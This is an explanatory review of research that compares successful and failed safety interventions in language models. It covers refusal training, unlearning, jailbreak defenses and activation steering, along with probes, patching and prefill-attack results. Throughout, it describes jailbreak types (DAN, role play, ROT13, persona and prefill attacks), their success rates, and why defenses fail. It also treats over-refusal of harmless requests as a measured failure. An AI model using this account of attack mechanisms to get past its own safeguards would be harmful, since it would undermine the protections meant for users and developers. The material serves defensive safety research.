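# Comparing failed and successful safety interventions in language models

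## Why a failed intervention is hard to interpret without a successful one

A safety intervention is a change to a language model, its training or the way it runs that is meant to prevent harmful output. Four common kinds are refusal training, unlearning, jailbreak defenses and activation steering. All of them work unevenly. For example, a model may refuse one wording of a request but answer another, or an unlearning method may erase one fact but leave a similar one in place. In a success-versus-failure comparison, researchers look for differences between the cases where an intervention worked and the cases where it did not, often by examining the model's internal computations. A single-outcome study covers only one of these groups.

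A project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, illustrates what is hard to learn without a successful intervention for comparison. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to screen the output of a story generator. The generator read three sentences of fiction and proposed a fourth, and the classifier had to reject any proposal that introduced a physical injury. The team then used adversarial training, in which people searched for injurious sentences that the classifier let through and the team retrained it on them. The three rounds used handwritten examples, machine paraphrases of those examples, and rewrites that contractors made with a tool that suggested word substitutions.

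Adversarial training helped by one measure, since contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to beat the final classifier, up from 13 for the original. But the team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through, and they did not get it. Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, reported in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10%.

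According to the post, a working system would have let the team run ablations, removing one component at a time to learn which ones mattered most. The team had a baseline and three successively trained classifiers, and attack times rose from each to the next, so every round of training had helped. But none of the four was robust, so comparing them could not show what makes a classifier robust. The random test set did not help either, because the four missed 2, 3, 2 and 2 of its 2,447 injurious sentences.

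The team also could not report that adversarial training does not work, because their own choices might explain the result. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline injuries, the team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the final tools, and the classifier may have been too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The classifier would still fail under each of these explanations. A second classifier that differed in one of these respects and succeeded would have helped distinguish between them.

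*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more successful filter, built at Anthropic, that screened a model's inputs and outputs for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, no outside tester found an attack that worked on all ten target questions. Because the filter worked, the researchers could measure how much each component contributed. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and one with ordinary harmlessness training about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The first figure is low, probably because testers had altered the questions to get past the filters, so the percentages apply only to these prompts. They still allow the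 components to be ranked, which Redwood's team could not do.

### The four interventions

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It has to be tested on both harmful and benign requests, since a model that refused everything would pass a test on harmful requests alone. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, without a system prompt or the safeguards added in production, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused 0% of benign requests on sensitive subjects. Complying with a harmful request and refusing a benign one are both failures, and which one occurs can depend on how the request is worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge when it was phrased as a circuit specification,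 but refused a blunter request for the same information.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. The developer assembles a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and a retain set, which contains material the model should still know. A typical method raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. The intervention succeeds if the model can no longer supply the unwanted knowledge, however the request is worded, and still has the rest. A stricter standard adds relearning, a brief fine-tuning after the unlearning. If the knowledge comes back quickly, the method probably suppressed it but left it in the weights. A collapsed model, which is so damaged that it fails at everything, also appears to have unlearned perfectly if it is scored only on the forget set.

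A jailbreak is a harmful request rewritten so that a safety-trained model answers it, although the model refuses the plain version. A jailbreak defense is anything developers add to prevent this, such as a filter or further training, so a successful jailbreak is a failed defense. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack obtained a harmful answer. The judge can be a rule, a model or a person, and each makes its own errors. For their bounty program, Sharma and colleagues counted an answer if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of technical content. A defense can also fail by blocking legitimate users. The version that withstood the testers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product, while a later version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.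 *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor system.

Activation steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. While the model generates text, the developer adds a steering vector to its internal state to push its behavior in a chosen direction, such as toward refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a subtler aim, which is to make replies more explanatory and constructive while preserving the model's refusals. Steering succeeds when the behavior moves in the intended direction and the text stays coherent. It fails when the behavior doesn't change or moves in the opposite direction, or when the text degenerates. An input on which steering moves the behavior in the opposite direction is called an anti-steerable example.

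### Tools for looking inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, each activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Some directions in this space correspond to concepts that people can name. To find a candidate direction for refusal, researchers subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average activation on harmful ones. They can then measure how far a new activation extends along that direction and compare this number across prompts.

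A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property or an outcome. The linear kind, which Cunningham and colleagues use in their filter, computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where *a* is the activation, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. An accurate probe establishes that the activation contains the information. The model may nevertheless make no use of it.

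Activation patching tests whether a model uses a given activation in producing its output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and checks whether the output changes. If copying an activation from a refused request into the run of a successful jailbreak makes the model refuse, something in that activation affects refusal. In a related test, the researcher removes a direction from the activations and checks whether the behavior changes.

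Averaging and probing require researchers to choose a property before looking for its direction, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for one concept. Researchers usually label the features afterward, based on the texts that activate them, and a label can be wrong or too narrow.

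### Why the rate among successes matters

Suppose a researcher examines 100 harmful requests that a model wrongly answered and finds a certain feature active in 90 of them. If the feature is also active in 90 of 100 requests that the model correctly refused, it explains nothing, because seeing it leaves the odds of failure exactly where they were. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of failure given the feature = prior odds of failure × (rate among failures ÷ rate among successes).

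Suppose 90% of failed interventions share a feature. Observing that feature in an intervention multiplies the odds that it failed by the feature's rate among failures divided by its rate among successes. If 90% of successful interventions also have the feature, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. If only 10% do, the multiplier is 9. A study of failures alone provides only the first rate, so the multiplier can't be calculated from it.

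Real cases tend to fall in between. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) ran three kinds of jailbreak against four open models, 720 attempts in all. At each step of the response, they subtracted the model's scores for words typical of refusal from its scores for words typical of compliance. The balance stayed on the side of compliance in 92.3% of the successful jailbreaks and 49.7% of the failed ones. Without the second figure, this pattern would look close to an explanation of success. But it was only about 1.9 times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones, and since 39.6% of all attempts succeeded, observing it raises the probability of success only to about 55%. Its absence is more informative, because only about 9% of attempts without it succeeded.

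Research on AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, has met the same problem. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 1,294 successful runs by agents operating graphical interfaces and found a detour or a loop in 51% of them, so finding a loop in a failed run is not enough to show that it caused the failure. *CocoonBench* (2026), a test of multilingual search agents, allows for this by applying its failure labels to correct runs as well. One label fitted 32.3% of the incorrect runs and 20.5% of the correct ones, so it is associated with failure, but much more weakly than the first figure alone would suggest.

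Even a very lopsided ratio can be misleading. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. One sparse autoencoder feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", was active in 42 of the 61 failures and only 3 of the 239 successes, so its activation rate was about 55 times higher in failures. The 45 sentences that activated it were those in which the object handed over was "the keys". One might infer that the model interprets these as encryption keys and that this confusion disrupts its processing of the rest of the sentence.

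The two researchers tested that explanation by removing the feature from the activations on those 45 sentences, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of improving. A probe on the raw activations also predicted failure as well as the 100 most informative features did. When they regenerated the sentences with five random seeds, the model still failed on "the keys" 75.0% to 93.3% of the time, but this feature was the strongest correlate in only one of the five runs. The comparison had correctly identified where the model fails, but only the intervention on the activations showed that the cause was still unknown. GPT-2 small is a tiny model and the task is unrelated to safety, but a feature that tracks a word in the prompt could just as easily be mistaken for a refusal mechanism.

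The choice of cases matters too. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes how the reported link between long coding-agent runs and failure reversed once researchers controlled for task difficulty.

### Units of comparison

The unit of comparison is the thing that succeeds or fails. It determines what the successes and failures have in common, and therefore which explanations remain possible.

| Unit | What differs between successes and failures | Question it can answer |
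|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The input; the model is the same | Why does this model refuse one request and answer another? |
| Fact | The piece of knowledge, under the same unlearning method | What makes some knowledge harder to erase? |
| Concept | The behavior that a steering vector targets | Which behaviors can a single direction control? |
| Model checkpoint | The saved state of the model's weights | What distinguishes a model that stays safe from one that relapses? |
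| Training method | The procedure; ideally, data and architecture are the same | Does the procedure itself make the difference? |

Refused and jailbroken prompts are plentiful, and when both run through identical weights, any difference in the activations must come from the input. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the comparison to a single refused request and its jailbroken version. But no number of prompts from one model can establish whether different training would have prevented the failures. That requires training a second model. Yuan and colleagues did this, changing only the safety-training method while holding the architecture and the amount of safety training fixed. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5, which is more realistic, but those models differ in many other ways.

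Redwood's difficulty seems specific to the training method. The team had many successes on individual sentences, since the classifier caught nearly every injury in the random test set, but they had none at the level of the training method, which was their main question.

Outcome comparisons are easy to confuse with another practice that researchers call contrastive. To compute a steering vector, researchers commonly collect pairs of examples, such as a harmful request and a harmless one, and subtract their activations. The examples in each pair differ in content, and no intervention has happened yet. An outcome comparison comes after the intervention. If the vector shifts the model's behavior as intended on 140 of 200 new prompts, the outcome comparison is between those 140 and the 60 on which it failed. Park and colleagues do both in one paper. They compute a refusal direction from paired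 harmful and benign prompts, and they separately compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones.

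## Refusal training: the same data under different training objectives

Refusal training uses a dataset and an objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. Some researchers train models on the same data under different objectives, then compare the models' behavior and internal computation to isolate the effect of the objective.

An early example is *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), which used artificial data to control exactly what makes a request unsafe. Each input combined a task with the text it applies to, as in "design a bicycle". Whether a request is unsafe depends on both parts, since designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is not. A grammar generated strings of 15 to 25 symbols, and two task symbols specified which substitutions the model should make in the string.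 For one kind of string, eight of the ten task symbols in the safety data were safe and two were unsafe, and for the other kind it was the reverse. The model had to carry out the substitutions on safe inputs and output a null symbol, the counterpart of a refusal, on unsafe ones.

A small model with about three million parameters first learned to follow every instruction. The team then applied one of three methods:

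- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred output, which for an unsafe input is the null symbol.
- Unlearning does the same and also lowers the probability of carrying out the unsafe instruction.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) widens the gap between the two outputs' probabilities, relative to the model before safety training.

All three methods produced the null symbol on plain unsafe inputs with at least 99.6% accuracy, but they differed in how well they resisted some jailbreaks. At the higher of two learning rates, jailbreaks that mixed a safe task with an unsafe one succeeded 88.1% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.5% after DPO and 27.1% after unlearning. Two other kinds of jailbreak succeeded at least 96% of the time against all three methods. One of these used task symbols missing from the safety data, much as a real attacker might switch to a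 language that the safety data didn't cover.

Jain and colleagues then examined ΔW, the difference between a layer's weights before and after safety training. ΔW was small, and unsafe inputs activated it strongly while safe inputs hardly did. Its output lay mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce. The activations of safe and unsafe inputs therefore formed two clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. Scaling ΔW beyond its trained size made the supervised fine-tuned model more resistant to jailbreaks without hurting its performance on safe inputs. This is causal evidence that ΔW produces refusal. They also found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, although those differ from their base versions in more than safety training.

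Jailbroken inputs got past this mechanism because their activations resembled those of safe inputs and ΔW barely affected them. But this analysis included only successful attacks. A jailbreak that adds a safe task may move the activations toward the safe cluster whether or not it works. The mixed-task attack usually failed against the DPO model, so its failed attempts could have been used to check this.

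### Three objectives on full-sized models

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three training objectives on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, for a total of nine trained models. The training data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) and consisted of 16,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails.

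Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes

L_SFT = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎),

where *x* is the request and *yₜ* is token *t* of the answer to imitate. For a harmful request, that answer is a refusal. Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) uses the same formula, but the text to imitate begins with a chain of reasoning about whether the request is harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote these chains.

The third objective, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), uses a preferred answer *y⁺* and a rejected answer *y⁻* to each prompt:

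L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ log σ(log [odds(y⁺ | x) ÷ odds(y⁻ | x)]),

where odds = P ÷ (1 − P), P is the probability of the answer averaged over its tokens, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, introduced that term after observing that training only on preferred answers made the rejected ones more likely too. It penalizes the model most when the rejected answer is the likelier of the two.

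The data did not match completely, because ORPO needs rejected answers. Nguyen and colleagues built its training set of 11,179 prompts from the original BeaverTails dataset. ORPO's results may partly reflect this difference, since refusal can depend heavily on the training data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on each of five harmless datasets, using the same objective. The model complied with 34% to 59% of harmful requests after training on three of the datasets, and with at most 1.4% after training on the other two.

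Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT. They measured wrongful refusals on 250 XSTest requests that sound harmful but are harmless.

| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
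| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
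| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rate in all six comparisons, although its lead over Ra-SFT on Qwen's StrongREJECT prompts is within the margin of error. In an appendix, the researchers say Ra-SFT reduced attack success the most, but their own figures contradict this. Ra-SFT did much better than SFT on StrongREJECT in Llama and Gemma but hardly better on WildJailbreak in Llama, and slightly worse in Qwen. It refused fewer harmless requests than SFT in every model.

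Hu and colleagues had already found that adding reasoning to safety fine-tuning made Llama-2-7B more resistant to attacks. Average attack success was 26.0% without reasoning and 7.6% with it. Most of the gain came from certain attacks. Success fell from 50.3% to 7.8% for requests in other languages, but only from 9.7% to 7.6% for persuasion. In about 15% of the remaining errors, the reasoning and the answer did not match, such as when sound reasoning was followed by an unsafe reply.

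### What differed inside the nine models

Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then measured the angles between the directions. In all three model families, SFT and ORPO produced directions closer to each other than to the one from Ra-SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the direction peaked in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after Ra-SFT.

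Timing may partly explain the gradual rise. A model that reasons before it answers does not have to settle on refusal by the end of the prompt, where the other models are about to begin refusing. But timing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama's Ra-SFT model often refused plain harmful requests without any visible reasoning, and its direction still differed from the other two.

The team next used activation patching to find the components that affect refusal. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token's activation separately. The researchers patched one component at a time, replacing its activations on harmful prompts with those from harmless ones. A score of 1 means the patch reproduced the harmless prompt's result, and 0 means it had no effect. Components with positive scores promote refusal,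 and those with negative scores suppress it.

They also broke down the StrongREJECT results by attack type, with 60 prompts per type. Four types (happy-to-help, DAN, Wikipedia and role play) frame the request to encourage an answer. Two others, disemvowel and ROT13, encode the request's text.

| Model | Training | Components with the largest effects | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
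| Llama | SFT | One attention head that suppresses refusal (−0.33) | Role play 65%, happy-to-help 56.7%, the rest roughly 20–30% |
| Llama | Ra-SFT | One MLP block that promotes refusal (+0.90) | Framing attacks, about 10–17% |
| Llama | ORPO | Several MLP blocks | Almost none |
| Gemma | SFT | Heads and MLP blocks about equally (+0.24 to +0.47) | Framing attacks, roughly 50–60% |
| Gemma | Ra-SFT | MLP blocks, the strongest suppressing refusal (−0.44) | Happy-to-help and Wikipedia, about 20% |
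| Gemma | ORPO | Heads and MLP blocks about equally (+0.24 to +0.47) | None |
| Qwen | SFT | MLP blocks that promote refusal | Mainly encoding attacks |
| Qwen | Ra-SFT | One MLP block that suppresses refusal (−0.36) | Mainly encoding attacks |
| Qwen | ORPO | MLP blocks, the strongest promoting refusal (+0.48) | Disemvowel, 18.3% |

In all three Ra-SFT models, MLP blocks dominate and their effects are uneven, which Nguyen and colleagues see as a common structure. But the strongest block promotes refusal in Llama and suppresses it in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominate under every training objective, so reasoning data cannot have caused their dominance there.

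### Whether internal structure predicts vulnerability

The researchers propose that a model's structure explains which attacks work on it. They suggest that framing attacks succeed against the SFT versions of Llama and Gemma because refusal in those models depends on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording. Qwen relies on MLP blocks, which would make it resistant to framing attacks but vulnerable to encoding attacks.

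Only Llama fits this account well. In Gemma's SFT model, attention heads and MLP blocks had similar effects. The same was true of Gemma's ORPO model, yet no attack worked on it, while framing attacks worked on the SFT model about half the time or more. Qwen's weakness seems to predate its refusal training, since each encoding attack already succeeded on more than 70% of prompts against the base version.

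There are nine models, one for each combination of family and objective, so differences between model families could easily produce any such correlation. A stronger test would alter the suspected component and check whether the matching attacks stop working. The team tried steering the dominant head in Llama's SFT model, but the output degenerated into repetition, so they could not measure attack success reliably. Steering one head in Gemma's SFT model left the overall rate on WildJailbreak at around 36%.

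Steering whole layers gave another reason for caution. In Gemma's Ra-SFT model, adding the refusal direction to the layers with the largest patching effects lowered attack success from 38.0% to 32.8%. Adding it to layers where the direction was large lowered the rate from 36.0% to 17.2%. The patching scores came from ordinary harmful requests, so they may reveal little about how a model processes disguised ones.

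### Variation between training runs

Nguyen and colleagues trained each of the nine models once. Their margins of error come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't include variation between training runs. Even without retraining, two evaluation runs of Gemma's ORPO model gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

Cao and colleagues repeated each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which gives a rough idea of the missing variation. The share of harmful requests answered differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Their models already refused harmful requests before this training, so the figures may not apply exactly here. Still, a 5-point difference between seeds could account for the WildJailbreak gap between SFT and Ra-SFT in Llama (2.5 points) and Qwen (1.3 points). ORPO's lead of 16 to 35 points over the next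 best method is harder to attribute to chance.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence for ORPO. It compared six objectives for training chat models on harmless tasks. The objectives differed little after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, attack success had risen most steeply under SFT and DPO and was lowest under ORPO. DPO also trains on pairs of preferred and unsafe rejected answers, so training on such pairs cannot by itself explain ORPO's advantage. Averaged over all training lengths, however, ORPO clearly outperformed SFT on only one of four datasets.

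Cao and colleagues also compared successes and failures within their own study. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models and compared the 84 that had become at least 10 points more compliant with harmful requests with the 54 that had not. They trained probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied those probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

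The probes worked as well as before at the last token of the request in every version, including those that now answered most harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, where the model computes its first word, versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. A control probe for request length also lost separation there, so fine-tuning affects this position in general, though the harmfulness probe's separation tracked refusal much more closely than the control's did.

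Cao and colleagues also compared requests within each model, which Jain and colleagues had not done for their jailbreaks. They used a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. Just before the answer, the harmful requests that a model answered had a median score of 0.39, and those it refused had a median of 0.62. At the end of the request itself, the answered ones still scored 0.95, so the activations contained information about harm even when the model complied. They did not intervene on either position, so the shift before the answer may cause the compliance or merely accompany it.

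### Refusal training fades after the first few tokens

Refusal training also has most of its effect near the start of the answer. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call alignment shallow if the model matches its safety data on the first few tokens but predicts later tokens almost as the base model would. Such a model refuses when it writes its own opening. In a prefill attack, someone supplies a compliant opening instead, and the model tends to continue it.

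In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far the predictions of the aligned Llama-3.1-8B diverged from the base model's at early and late positions in responses. On harmful prompts, the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, fell from about 1.8 at the first token to about 0.5 by the twentieth.

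They also counted base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, and took them as signs of unfinished safety training. At later positions, they found about 35 in harmful contexts and 25 in benign ones, most of them punctuation or formatting. This count is weak evidence. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the base model must favor some tokens wherever the two models differ. The count was also higher at early positions (45 and 30), where safety training had changed the model most.

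An intervention by Bach and colleagues gave better evidence. While the aligned model was generating, they penalized tokens in proportion to how much the base model preferred them. The success rate of prefill attacks with four-token openings fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most capability tests. Like the enlarged ΔW in Jain and colleagues' experiments, the penalty pushes the model further in the direction training had already moved it. The result supports the view that training did not change the model enough at later positions, although the formatting tokens themselves may not be what matters.

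Lyu and colleagues attribute the fading to how predictable refusals are. Once an answer begins with an apology, even a base model can guess much of the rest, so those tokens contribute little to the loss and cause little learning. If the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction is smaller than C√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. In practice the probabilities rose quickly after the opening but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. The theory therefore predicts weaker learning at later positions but doesn't show that learning almost vanishes there. Bach and colleagues instead propose that the training signal weakens because later tokens depend on a longer context.

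If predictability is the cause, training on text that is harder to predict, such as reasoning about a particular request, should produce changes that extend further into the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a reasoning-based safety method kept the model's divergence from its base model high across later tokens on safety prompts and low on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before answering, and the divergence is greatest near the decision that ends the assessment, then fades. Both results fit the prediction, but they come from new training methods that also differ from SFT in other ways.

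Bach and colleagues also built their correction into the weights, so that it would not require running two models at once. They trained each model to imitate an exaggerated version of itself, with predictions pushed further from the base model's. In harmful contexts, they also penalized the 100 tokens the base model favored most. The prefill attacks used longer openings than before.

| Model | Prefill attack success before | After |
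|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general capability tests stayed within about 1.5 points. The relative reductions range from 48% to 98%, and only Llama-2 reaches the 96–98% that the researchers' introduction gives for all the model families. The researchers also compared their repair on Llama-2 with an earlier one that augments the safety data. The earlier method reduced prefill success to 0.8%, almost as low as theirs did, so targeting base-favored tokens may have contributed little to the gain on that model.

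## Jailbreak prompts: attempts that worked and attempts that did not

Comparing successful and failed jailbreaks on a single model avoids variation between training runs, since the same weights process every prompt. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025; first posted in 2024) built a large dataset for this comparison. They wanted to know whether a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it has written anything, predict whether the jailbreak will succeed, and whether the same patterns predict success for different kinds of jailbreak. If they do, a single defense might also stop kinds of attack that its developers have never seen.

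### A grid of requests and methods

The researchers rewrote each of 300 harmful requests using 35 attack methods. Some methods give the model an amoral persona, some ask for the answer in a particular format, such as an encyclopedia article, and others disguise the request's text. The 10,800 attempts reported in the paper consist of these 10,500 jailbreak prompts and the 300 requests in their original wording. A later method for explaining individual jailbreaks uses the same dataset.

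The dataset combines each of its 300 requests with every method, so a difference in success rate between two methods reflects the methods rather than the requests. If it had instead used personas for requests about fraud and disguised text for requests about weapons, a higher success rate for personas could have come from either the method or the topic. The design also allows requests to be compared, since each is tried with the same methods. The dataset may have gaps, however, because the paper's charts of success rates omit two computer-optimized attacks for every model except Gemma.

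Kirch and colleagues ran the prompts on five open models and labeled the responses with the HarmBench judge, a language model that classifies whether a response carries out the harmful request. An answer that does so counts as a success even if it includes warnings, but a vague or incoherent one does not. This judge's success rates correlated at 0.82 with a second judge's across combinations of method and model. That supports comparisons between methods, but the probes are trained on individual responses, and the correlation does not measure how often the judges give the same response the same label.

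Most methods rarely worked. The median method succeeded on 2% to 26% of requests, depending on the model, while the best one succeeded on 14% for Llama 3.2 and over 90% for Ministral. These rates can depend heavily on the setup. In a 2024 workshop version of the paper, Kirch, Field and Casper reported an 83% success rate on Gemma for a method that places five invented dialogues before the request. In the published version, no method exceeded 35% on Gemma.

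### Predicting the outcome from the prompt

The team trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. Each probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all of the model's layers, and had no access to the response. The researchers sampled equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time, and set aside 20% of the examples for testing. They compared three kinds of probe:

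- The linear probe relies on one weighted sum of the activation's numbers.
- The MLP probe first computes eight weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero and then combines the results. This lets it recognize success by several different patterns.
- The transformer probe converts the activation into a sequence of eight vectors and processes them with two layers of attention.

All three probes did well on jailbreak methods that also appeared in their training data, with accuracy above 80% on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Ministral, and at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen. The team then held out each of the most successful methods in turn, training new probes on all the other methods and testing them on the missing one. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy over these held-out methods for the linear, MLP and transformer probes, in that order.

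| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Accuracy on known methods | Accuracy on held-out methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 77 / 75 / 70% | 47 / 52 / 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 87 / 86 / 88% | 62 / 55 / 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 83 / 81 / 81% | 64 / 55 / 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 89 / 87 / 88% | 79 / 74 / 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4% | 81 / 81 / 79% | 41 / 51 / 48% |

Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, and it was far below 50% on some individual methods. Ministral was the exception, and according to the researchers it had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

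### What the drop in accuracy can and cannot establish

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt. The drop in the probes' performance on unfamiliar methods shows that a developer cannot rely on a probe trained on known attacks to detect a new kind. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a probe could do well on known methods without detecting why any particular attempt works.

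Suppose one attack method succeeds on 180 of 300 requests and another on 6 of 300. A probe that detected only the method, and predicted success for the first and failure for the second, would be right about 474 of the 600 attempts, or 79%, which is close to the accuracies in the table. The method would also be easy to detect, since activations in the workshop version clustered by attack method. In that version, Kirch and colleagues warned that their probes might have learned to identify the method instead of whether an attack succeeded.

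Such a probe would tend to make the same prediction for every prompt that used an unfamiliar method. If the method succeeded on 10% of requests, the probe's accuracy would be 10% if it always predicted success and 90% if it always predicted failure. The published tests seem to have used all 300 prompts for most held-out methods, without balancing successes and failures, so either extreme was possible. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the signs of success had reversed.

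The workshop version did balance its held-out sets, so a probe that only recognized methods would have scored about 50%. On Gemma, the only model in that version, the linear probe averaged 64% and the MLP probe 59%, so the probes generalized only slightly to new methods.

A probe may also have found a feature common to all methods but put the boundary between success and failure in the wrong place for a new one. For example, a method might shift the activations of all its prompts by a similar amount, leaving every prompt on the same side of the boundary. The successful prompts could still score higher than the failed ones. Researchers could check for this by measuring how well the probe ranks prompts within the new method, which accuracy does not capture. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

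A more direct solution would be to train a probe on the successes and failures of a single method, so that it couldn't tell them apart by recognizing the method. The crossed dataset allows this in principle, but most methods have too few successes. On Gemma and Llama 3.1, the median method succeeded on about 12 of the 300 requests.

### Shifting activations toward predicted failure

Whatever the probes had learned, it might have no effect on the model's behavior. To find out, the team changed the activations in each model's middle layer so that the probe would predict a failed jailbreak. They did this at every token of the prompt and the response. For the linear probe, they moved each activation *h* against the probe's weights *w*:

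h′ = h − αw,

where α sets the strength of the shift. The MLP probe has no single direction to follow, so they used gradient descent:

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h,

where *L* is the squared difference between the probe's output and a target value that stands for failure, and η is the step size. Repeating this step moves the activation gradually toward one that the probe associates with failure.

The researchers tested these defenses on 100 harmful requests. Average compliance across the five models was 21.0% without intervention, 15.2% with the linear probe's defense, 12.8% with the transformer's and 4.8% with the MLP's. Safety fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 11.8%. Shifts in the opposite direction raised compliance, so the features the probes used affect whether a model complies.

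The MLP defense changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.1 points on any model, while fine-tuning lowered them by up to 1.9 points. But the team had chosen the strength of the shifts partly to preserve MMLU scores, and the test cannot detect unnecessary refusals. In the workshop version, the MLP defense reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 17% to 6%, but it also seems to have caused some unnecessary refusals. The reported ratios of harmless to harmful compliance imply that compliance with harmless requests fell from roughly 70% to 60%.

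The 100 requests were plainly worded and used no jailbreaks, so the experiment does not show that the defenses would have stopped the attacks used to train the probes. Some requests, such as one for a diversified stock portfolio, were not clearly harmful, so part of the fall in compliance may come from refusing reasonable requests.

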